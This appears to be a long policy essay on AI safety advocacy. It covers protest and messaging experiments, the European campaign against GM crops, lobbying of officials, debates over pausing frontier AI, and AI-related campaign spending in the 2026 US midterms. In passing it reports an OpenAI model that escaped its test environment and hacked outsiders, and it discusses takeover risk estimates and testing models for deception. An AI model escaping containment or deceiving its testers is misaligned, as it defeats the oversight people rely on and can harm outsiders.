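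Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them but increased support for the moderate group, because its tactics looked milder by contrast. In the second experiment, about climate change, average support for the moderate group was 73 when the other group used radical tactics and 69 when it did not. Willingness to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events rose by a similar amount.

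A radical agenda had no such effect on support. AI campaigners sometimes hope that demanding a permanent ban will make a safety law look reasonable by comparison, but the experiments provide little evidence for this. Simpson and colleagues also acknowledge that their design favoured a contrast, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. Outside an experiment, a company's lobbyists would try to persuade people that the two groups were the same.

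### Extinction or everyday harms

Campaigners also disagree about what to tell the public. Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, then asked what worried them. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms.

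The objection is therefore wrong about what individuals worry about. It may still hold for legislatures, which have limited time and might choose between a bill on extinction and a bill on biased hiring software, but an experiment with headlines can't test that.

Another objection is that warnings of extinction don't move people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the open letter and statement of 2023, and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

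In October 2025 the same researchers tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, though, existential risk came fourth.

This method can only rank messages, so one theme has to come last even if all of them persuade people. Picking a message in a survey also doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. People in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom saw them as a political issue and thought retraining was their own responsibility, which is another reason to doubt the winning theme.

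*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample to the psychological argument because it affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not abstract to its audience, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, the extinction message may work better as AI systems do more frightening things in public.

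Social Change Lab ran a stronger test in Britain in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so at least some were willing to do more than answer questions. Job losses were much less motivating than in the American study, which suggests that no single ranking holds everywhere. Transformer reported that the group also found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, so the harm that most alarms people may not be the one that gets them to act.

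ControlAI talks only about extinction, on the grounds that vaguer worries lead to weak laws, and these experiments don't refute that. A person who signs a petition because data centres use too much water may be satisfied when the operators recycle it, and a worried parent may be satisfied with an age check. Neither remedy would slow the training of frontier models. Trippenbach and colleagues expect anger about everyday harms to create demand for broader controls, but they did not test this. Researchers could do so by recruiting people with messages about jobs or children and later asking them to support limits on training.

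One compromise is to raise immediate concerns before catastrophic risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. The most effective argument for safety rules began with jobs, children and privacy, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked outsiders, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are small and have no control group, so this is more a promising idea than a finding. It would suit a mass campaign better than a private meeting, where a legislator has time to hear the whole argument.

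### How Europe turned against GM crops

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops achieved what many AI campaigners hope for. Few people had thought about the issue at first, but within about three years governments stopped approving the crops, even though they were profitable and no one could trace a disaster to them.

Activists had questioned the safety of genetically modified (GM) crops since the 1980s, with little success. In February 1996 British supermarkets began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was labelled as GM, its price was low, and it sold well. Between 1996 and 1999, however, public opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. In June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The EU approved no new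 GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, a halt known as the de facto moratorium.

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after years of official assurances that beef was safe. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but when officials later said that GM food was also safe, fewer people believed them.

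Protest helped extend the scare from beef to GM food, which it might not have reached otherwise. Later in 1996, campaigners blockaded the American ships that brought the first GM soya to Europe, mixed with ordinary soya. Most of the protests were small and theatrical. Activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's headquarters, and others took off their clothes at the World Food Summit. Newspapers covered the protests heavily and became more hostile towards GM food. The same groups had achieved little before 1996, so protest probably would not have been enough without the scare.

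Retailers acted before the EU did. Iceland, a British supermarket chain, announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own products, and by spring 1999 all the major British supermarkets had done the same. Removing them cost little, because GM ingredients were only slightly cheaper and offered shoppers no other benefit. Once one chain advertised its food as free of GM ingredients, the others risked losing customers if they did not follow. Competition encouraged restraint in this case, unlike competition among AI developers, which discourages it.

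National governments turned public opposition to GM crops into policy. Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize in 1997 although the EU had approved it. Green parties, which had long opposed the crops, joined the governments of several countries. New GM crops needed EU approval before anyone could sell them, and five governments together had enough votes to deny them the required majority. The European Commission could have tried to force approvals through but chose not to.

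Protest here coincided with supportive public opinion and political allies, as in Giugni's combined result. Harrison's high estimate of protest's effect on the moratorium is plausible under those conditions, but protest would have added much less without the food scare or the national vetoes. American activists campaigned against the same crops in the 1990s, but they had no comparable food scare and faced a federal government that supported the technology, and farmers kept planting the crops.

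The European campaign against GM crops changed where companies could use the technology more than whether they developed it. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Europe also continued to import GM soya for animal feed.

AI campaigners have some of the same advantages. The public is already uneasy about AI, and the London march shows that a few hundred people can get press coverage. The GM case suggests that a crisis of trust can help campaigners even if it is logically unrelated to the danger that concerns them.

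But GM food offered shoppers almost no benefit, while many people use AI every day and would miss it. Frontier developers don't need supermarkets to reach the public, and the businesses that buy AI generally want better models. GM crops also had little military value, unlike AI. A European country could keep GM crops out of its own fields regardless of what the United States did, but a French ban on training frontier models would not protect France from a dangerous system built in California.

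European law helped the opponents of GM crops, because a crop could not be sold without approval and they could win by preventing a decision. An American company needs no government's approval to train a more powerful AI model, so its opponents have to get a law passed first. The closest they can come to blocking an approval is to block the local permit that a developer needs to build a data centre.

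## Persuading officials, and how much to ask of them

Campaigners who need a law can appeal directly to the people who write and enforce laws. This approach, called inside advocacy, includes private briefings, testimony to committees and help with drafting bills. It also includes secondments, in which an outside organisation lends a staff member to a government office.

This can work without public pressure because officials make many decisions that few voters follow and that the officials themselves don't fully understand. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts whose shared view guides such officials. The experts agree on what causes a problem, what counts as evidence about it, and what policy should achieve. Haas had studied the Mediterranean, where marine scientists, some of them working inside ministries, helped bring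 governments that distrusted one another into a joint plan against pollution. He expected such experts to matter most when officials are unsure what to do.

### Two attempts to advise on nuclear weapons

In 1945 some of the scientists who knew most about the atomic bomb tried to change how the United States would use it. In June seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, warned the War Department that a surprise attack on Japan would lead to a nuclear arms race. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. In July the physicist Leo Szilard organized a petition, signed by 70 people, asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them.

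Both appeals failed. On June 1, ten days before the date of Franck's report, a committee advising Truman had recommended using the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. Officials also consulted a panel of four other physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, who replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Szilard's petition went through General Groves's office, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. The scientists did better after the war, when they could speak publicly and Congress was considering a bill. They lobbied against military control of atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge of it.

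By November 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, had just failed to get defence money for the Soviets, because his colleagues feared that voters would resent foreign aid. Ashton Carter, a physicist at Harvard, had been studying with colleagues how the Soviets might lose control of the weapons. Carter briefed Nunn and Richard Lugar, a senior Republican, and two days later gave the same briefing to senators of both parties over breakfast. Within a week the Senate approved a new version of Nunn's plan by 86 votes to 8, and Congress let the Pentagon spend $400 million on it.

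The Nunn-Lugar programme paid to move, guard and destroy weapons. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up the warheads on their soil, and over two decades the programme helped deactivate more than 7,500 warheads. Much of this account comes from people with a stake in it, including Carter, who later became defence secretary. Nunn already wanted to act, and the briefing gave him an argument that other senators could accept.

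The Chicago scientists knew as much about the bomb as anyone, so expertise doesn't explain the difference. But they disagreed with the physicists whom officials trusted more, and they asked the government to hold back a weapon on which it had spent about $2 billion. Carter's group agreed among themselves, and they brought a committee chairman an affordable proposal that would leave hardly any American worse off. A request to halt frontier AI looks more like Franck's, while a request to fund testing looks more like Carter's.

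### Experiments on legislators

An advocate who gets a meeting may have picked a legislator who was already sympathetic. Experiments deal with this by choosing at random which legislators to contact.

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment on AI policy with a think tank, The Future Society. They emailed more than 7,300 American state legislators. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and a control group received a plainer message. They then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the links, signed up for a webinar, or attended it. Stories and expertise each raised engagement by about 30% over the plain message, and neither clearly beat the other. So an advocate without a technical background can get an office's attention with a story. But the person clicking may have been an aide, and the study didn't track how the legislators voted.

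In New Hampshire in 2006, Daniel Bergan randomly chose which state representatives would receive emails from supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill. The emails raised support on the key votes by roughly 20 percentage points. In a later study in Michigan, he and Richard Cole had constituents phone randomly chosen legislators about an anti-bullying bill, and the calls raised the chance of a vote in favour by about 12 points.

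These effects are large for such a cheap method, perhaps suspiciously large. A state legislature has at most a few hundred members, so chance can easily inflate an estimate. By contrast, *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Adam Zelizer and two colleagues, reports four field experiments on professional lobbying in two state legislatures that found no detectable effect.

Constituents' messages may have worked because constituents can withhold their votes, which experts and lobbyists can't do. If so, the results are evidence of the effect of small-scale electoral pressure more than of persuasion. It is also easier to influence a state representative on bullying, where few donors care about the result, than a member of Congress on frontier AI.

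### ControlAI's supporters

ControlAI combines briefings by its staff with messages from constituents. It counts about 125 UK lawmakers as supporters. Even if they all sat in Parliament, they would make up less than a tenth of the more than 1,400 members across its two houses.

Some action did follow from such support, including the Lords debates and the British bill. In Canada, ControlAI's only employee there brought together a cross-party group of MPs who signed its statement, and Parliament then held a series of hearings on superintelligence. This account comes from Ségerie's essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), which recommends ControlAI's methods to others. The briefings probably contributed to the hearings, although news coverage may also have influenced the MPs.

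All of these are early steps in the causal chain. No government has adopted the prohibition and no developer has changed its plans because of it. The tally of supporters also counts a new backbencher the same as a committee chair. Nunn-Lugar depended on two senators who held the right posts, and one convinced minister might help ControlAI more than the next fifty signatures. Its staff could reply that they have to start with people willing to meet them, and that ministers listen to their own MPs.

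### Is political will the bottleneck?

Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, argues that people worried about AI should put much more of their effort into meetings like these. He warns that he has an interest in the conclusion, because CeSIA does this work.

1. People already know of measures that would reduce the risk, and developers are not applying them.
2. Competition discourages companies from applying them voluntarily, so governments have to require it.
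3. Governments don't require it, mainly because most of the people who shape AI policy have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.
4. Enough conversations would change their minds.
5. The field employs several researchers for every advocate.
6. So an extra hour of work does more good in advocacy than in research.

Ségerie argues that companies neglect known measures. He cites ratings by SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management. The best company, Anthropic, scored 35%, while a company that adopted every good practice found in the industry would have scored 59%. The gap between those scores supports him, but 59% is still well short of SaferAI's standard, so there may be more left to invent than he allows. One reader objected that existing tests might not work on systems that keep learning after release. Ségerie conceded that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence,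 but answered that outside testing and incident reports are how people would discover that current methods were failing, and that companies won't volunteer data that might justify restricting them.

He also uses estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, of how much political will could achieve. Greenblatt first put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is now, and 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement. He later raised the second figure to about 19%. By his revised estimate, such an agreement would still reduce the risk, but by 58% relative to the 45% baseline instead of 84%.

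The evidence about officials is more mixed. Ségerie guesses that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never discussed catastrophic risk seriously, and says that at least a third of those he has met in international forums didn't know that serious people worry about it. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, and the number had been doubling every five and a half months. Ségerie counts about three who make some sacrifice to push for safety.

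Industry meets officials far more often than civil society or academics do. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Companies and their associations had 84 of them, civil society had 12 and academics had one. Google alone had ten. These figures measure access, which isn't the same as influence. In December of that year, negotiators agreed the EU's AI Act, which most of those companies wanted weaker.

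Ségerie argues that civil society often fails to mention extinction even when it has the chance. He searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader who checked them with an AI model found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control in some form. Ségerie then reread the likeliest ones and judged that about nine described a threat to humanity's existence. His argument still holds, though his original search understated how often the submissions raised these risks.

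Policymakers may also have heard the argument and rejected it. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, reported after a summit in Delhi that officials in global policy circles consider talk of very powerful AI impolite and suspect that it serves American interests. Ségerie thinks this calls for advocates who are independent of American companies. He also lists expert disagreement as an obstacle, naming the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun and many economists. This obstacle matters more than he suggests, because if experts are divided, as physicists were in 1945, officials can choose the advice they prefer, and more meetings won't create an epistemic community.

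Ségerie's evidence that conversations change minds is a study in which David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that ten-minute doorstep talks moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that one meeting with a busy adviser achieves almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same thing repeatedly from independent people. That is plausible, but the study tested voters rather than officials, and ten conversations may not have a large effect either. Even a persuaded official may do nothing if donors and voters want something else.

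Ségerie's ratio of researchers to advocates, roughly the three to one that Dickens cited, comes from a count by Jason Green-Lowe, who led a Washington lobbying group that had struggled to get funding. Green-Lowe found only about 56 full-time advocates in the United States. Ségerie would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher, but the ratio alone doesn't show whether that would be better. Carter's briefing took days, but it drew on a study that he and his colleagues had already done. It would be more useful to compare what the next advocate and the next researcher would each add, but nobody has measured that.

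The case for more advocacy is still fairly strong, mainly because so few people do it. Ségerie wants more research on how to persuade people, and he uses one experiment on misbehaving models in all his presentations to policymakers. He is less convincing when he treats officials' ignorance as the main obstacle, since many of them have reasons not to act.

### A halt, a test or a head start

Deciding what to tell officials becomes more urgent as advocates get more meetings with them. Ségerie describes a joint submission from about ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. The submission named no specific risk, because its drafters feared that officials would stop reading if it did. CeSIA spent two weeks deciding whether to sign, then declined and sent its own submission.

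By autumn 2026 the disagreement was public and concerned aims as well as tone. *AISN #85*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), described a choice between convincing developers to stop advancing their models and making sure that the most responsible developers lead. Others want governments to begin with transparency and testing.

PauseAI, MIRI and ControlAI openly ask for a halt. The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, defends this by arguing that too much regulation would delay a useful technology, while too little might be fatal. She also doubts that a halt would last too long, because people would still want the benefits of AI. Ball worries much more about regulating too early, since he expects hasty rules to last and doesn't trust the American government to write good ones. Ségerie traces their disagreement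 to how large they think the danger is. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover near one in two will accept bad rules that someone who thinks the chance is tiny would reject.

The case for asking officials to require testing first is that it is a smaller request and produces information that could later justify a larger one. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier development without stopping it. *保安全还是保速度？* (Lü Qian, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the proposal, in which an American standards body, modelled on the one that oversees stockbrokers, would have independent testers check models for deception and for dangerous skills in hacking and biology. Anthropic promised outside evaluators nearly the access of an employee, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the general idea. Trump and Nvidia's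 chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected a slowdown. Other critics noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and that costly tests would burden small competitors more than large ones.

Testing also can't hold back development on its own. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, distinguishes the ability to measure a danger from the ability to hold back development when the danger requires it. A testing law supplies the first, but it supplies the second only if somebody has the power and the will to stop a model that fails.

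The essayist Scott Alexander wants the most careful developers to stay in front in case the world fails to get a global pause. In Alexander (2026), *Against SURA*, he calls the pause Plan A and still regards it as the best outcome. Under Plan C, the fallback, the companies that take alignment seriously would build up a lead over the rest and stop together just short of superintelligence. They would then do alignment research with the help of their very advanced models and release the result just before less careful rivals catch up, so a six-month lead would give them six months for the research.

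Alexander argues against a position he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Its supporters want safety-minded companies to stop regardless of what rivals do, and safety-minded employees to resign. He thinks this would ruin Plan C and add almost nothing to the chance of Plan A.

Greenblatt's estimates can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, and that the risk of a takeover is 19% with a pause and 45% without one. The overall risk is then 0.10 × 19% + 0.90 × 45% = 42.4%. If a wave of resignations raised the chance of a pause to 11%, the overall risk would fall to about 42.1%. But if the resignations also made the leading companies more careless, and this raised the risk without a pause by more than about 0.3 percentage points, they would do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate either effect that precisely. Jacob Coxon's resignation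 was widely noticed, but Anthropic lost only one researcher out of thousands of employees, so Alexander's worry seems to apply less to a single public departure than to an exodus.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander attacks the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A company could halt its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. It could define the pause in terms of its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. Irving also denies that it is always easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do than to get it to pause alone. To keep such a promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies rarely do.

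Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. In Buterin (2026), *Contra Scott on SURA*, he cites a principle he learned from Alexander's own early essays, that people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. He argues that Plan C fails this test because every developer who thinks itself the responsible one would have the same reason to race, and that in practice it is the same as the plan of nationalists who simply want America to win.

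Alexander can answer that rivals will race no matter what Anthropic does. The bigger problem with Plan C is that it depends on trust. It works only if a company that has spent years and billions of dollars getting ahead gives up its lead when that lead is worth most, and outsiders can't force it to.

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, its critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also said the company had used its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

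The Center for AI Safety organised the statement and made more specific charges. It said Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the centre said it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that the centre had led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed.

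The leaders of ControlAI, PauseAI and MIRI signed, as did Irving and Ségerie. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. This mix makes the signers hard to dismiss as one faction. It also limits what they can ask for together, because some would tell a legislator to ban superintelligence and others would say to leave developers alone. The text ends with a call to "reject" Anthropic's pursuit of power, but it doesn't name a law or policy.

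Anthropic's general defence is that a careful company can change the whole industry by succeeding. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be safe as well as capable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". They may think so partly because Anthropic is so close to the front of AI development, where Alexander wants a careful company to be.

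The statement did not deter investors, and the share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record. It could matter more to the people Anthropic hopes to hire, and to officials who had treated the company as speaking for AI safety. If those officials conclude that AI safety is just a quarrel between insiders, the statement will have made the next briefing harder.

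## Elections and campaign money

An official who finds a briefing convincing may still vote the other way to win re-election. Donors can take advantage of this by trying to choose who wins, by punishing one sitting politician to deter others from taking up the subject, or by buying access to whoever holds the seat when a bill is under discussion. Groups devoted to AI tried all three in the American midterms of November 2026.

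### What each kind of influence would look like

Spending money to choose winners changes policy only if it changes the result and the winner then votes differently from the way the loser would have. Political scientists have found the first condition hard to meet. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on whom people vote for was zero. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer. Campaigning had more effect in primaries, where every candidate belongs to the same party. Other researchers have found that television advertising changes some votes, and more in obscure contests than in presidential ones. A donor is therefore more likely to change the result in a crowded primary where the candidates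 are little known.

Deterrence is harder to detect, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. The evidence would be legislators dropping bills after a colleague came under attack, with those in the least secure seats backing down most. The cryptocurrency industry supplied the model for this strategy. In 2024 its super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and claimed credit when he lost. The next year Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted, but Republicans had won control of Congress by then, and most of them favoured such a law anyway.

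The evidence on access is better. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The organisation told some offices that the attendees were donors and told others only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to meet the attendees when told they were donors. The experiment didn't track how members later voted.

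### The two networks and their money

Leading the Future launched with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. By October it had stalled, reporting no new donations for the previous quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

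Public First is built the same way, with Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic had given Public First's parent nonprofit $40 million by the election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own. Anthropic requires that its gifts pay only for public education, but this condition may matter less than it seems to. A nonprofit whose educational work is already paid for can spend other donors' money on campaigns, and it doesn't have to name those donors.

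Smaller groups joined the safety side. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire, set up one called You Can Push Back. Guardrails Alliance drew support from tech workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together drew it from Democratic donors. The last two were less concerned with extinction than with who controls AI, and they wanted to make it embarrassing to take the industry's money.

Published totals for the cycle vary because trackers count different things. Gage cites Transformer's tracker, which showed AI-focused super PACs spending $72.3 million by November 6. Groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million of this, and groups that wanted lighter ones spent $27.9 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Late or missing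 filings may explain part of the gap. In the South Carolina Senate race, for instance, federal records showed $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network when press reports gave $4.8 million.

The tracker's results page (White, *Election results*) gives a third figure, $112 million, which covers only the general election but includes crypto super PACs. Crypto groups spent $170 million over the whole cycle, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Adding the $79 million for AI gives roughly the $250 million that White reports for the two industries together.

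Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a higher figure for AI alone, more than $180 million, because it counts donations from companies and executives rather than the groups' spending on candidates. The two AI trackers' totals also leave out some money in state politics. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Meta has funded super PACs to shape AI policy in Texas and California.

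### Why the win rates mislead

By midsummer, both networks seemed to be winning nearly all their races. A press article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website reported that Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of their 26 completed primaries. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost one.

A group can build a high win rate by giving money to candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake claimed 86 winners in 93 races in 2026, or 92%. White found that it had won all 74 safe races and 10 of the 18 close ones. A group with no influence would expect to win the same 74 and about half of the 18, which comes to 83 of 92, or 90%.

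Leading the Future made similar choices, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive races and lost all of them. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews, a Democrat, beat the candidate she called "Data Center Darline".

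Of the candidates Gage names as backed by Public First, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First backed a Republican, Scott Singer. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and a candidate's party predicted the result much better than which side of the AI debate had paid for the advertisements.

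The same swing inflated the success rate of the groups that campaigned against the industry's allies. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed ten general-election candidates between them (11 if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both opposed, is counted twice), and all ten lost. Nine were Republicans, in a very bad year for their party. The swing to the Democrats can't explain the loss of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, who is a Democrat, but one race is weak evidence.

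The best evidence that AI money decided a race comes from the primaries, as Kalla and Broockman's work would predict. In one crowded Texas contest, American Mission paid for nearly half of all the advertising on behalf of Gober, the eventual Republican nominee, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In North Carolina, Public First spent $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who led by little more than 1,000 votes on election night, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), and went on to win. The margin was small enough that the money could plausibly have decided the race. But it would have changed AI policy only if Foushee's rival would have voted differently from her, and two Democrats from the same district might well vote alike.

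### Alex Bores and the 12th District

The two networks fought each other hardest over a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman with a master's degree in computer science, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th District. Democrats win the district easily, so the primary would decide who went to Congress.

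Leading the Future made Bores its main target and spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First responded by spending about $15 million to support him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts total spending in his favor at $19 million, including money from other safety groups such as Larsen's. More than two-fifths of the two networks' combined spending on primaries was for or against Bores.

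Bores came second on June 23. Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you", and promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores. That autumn he called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Leading the Future's $8 million probably did not decide the race. Lasher was already the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had put $10 million behind him. Outside spending in support of Bores was also about twice the outside spending against him. Public First's spending may have made Bores better known or made him look like the candidate of one AI company. Nothing published so far separates these effects.

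Even if the attacks caused Bores's defeat, the industry gained very little from it, because the winner, Lasher, also supports regulation, though he has less technical knowledge and may give the subject less time. A defence of the spending has to rest on deterrence. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that strategies like this are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future was signalling that it would target anyone who pushed for regulation without consulting the industry.

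But Public First was also showing legislators who were thinking of sponsoring a safety bill that they might get help if they were attacked. They could see that Bores had attracted $8 million in attacks and at least $15 million in support. Reassuring legislators in this way may be the most useful thing that safety money can do, since a threat is much less effective when the target expects help. However, Public First could not afford to spend $15 million on every state legislator who writes a bill, and a less famous one might reasonably doubt that help would come.

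### How much voters cared

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the founder of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said it found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

The two findings are compatible if NBC's respondents could call several issues major while Cygnal's had to pick one, as the wording of the findings suggests. Neither question measured whether anyone switched parties. If 1% of voters had switched because of AI, all in the same direction, the margin would have moved by two percentage points, enough to decide only the closest races.

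Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Earlier polling by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, supports this conclusion. It found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

Candidates nevertheless treated the subject as a winning one. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic advertisements about holding technology companies to account in 136 federal and governors' races, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. One of the advertisements attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, for having the support of an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight campaigns against big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep running these advertisements, but it fairly points out that campaigns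 test a message before they spend heavily on it.

Most of these advertisements were about the cost of living or billionaires buying favours in Washington, while a few warned of AI's dangers. The voters who rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures may have been thinking about their electricity bills. A new member of Congress could satisfy nearly all of these voters without limiting how companies train frontier models.

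### What remains of the threat

Fear of industry money seems to have weakened by the autumn, when at least one candidate in a close race took one of the boldest positions on AI. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence. A pro-AI group spent about $1 million to help his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, but El-Sayed won. Sherrod Brown also returned to the Senate, although the crypto industry had spent $64 million to keep him out.

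The threat of campaign spending may have deterred politicians more before anyone had tested it. Governor Kathy Hochul weakened the RAISE Act in December 2025, four months after the super PAC Leading the Future launched. Ordinary lobbying could explain that just as well, and she was also facing re-election.

By October Leading the Future seemed more interested in gaining allies than in defeating opponents. It spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. The spending makes sense as a way to buy access or add an easy win to the group's record, but not as an attempt to elect opponents of regulation or frighten its supporters. The election probably damaged access less than other forms of influence, because a donor doesn't need to look powerful to get it. Companies can also get access without campaign money. Senior European Commission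 officials don't stand for election, yet most of their meetings on AI were with companies.

Safety groups also need access, particularly to Republicans. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes there, so Democrats would need four Republican votes to pass them. Of the five Republicans Gage lists as Public First's candidates, only Pete Ricketts of Nebraska will be in the Senate.

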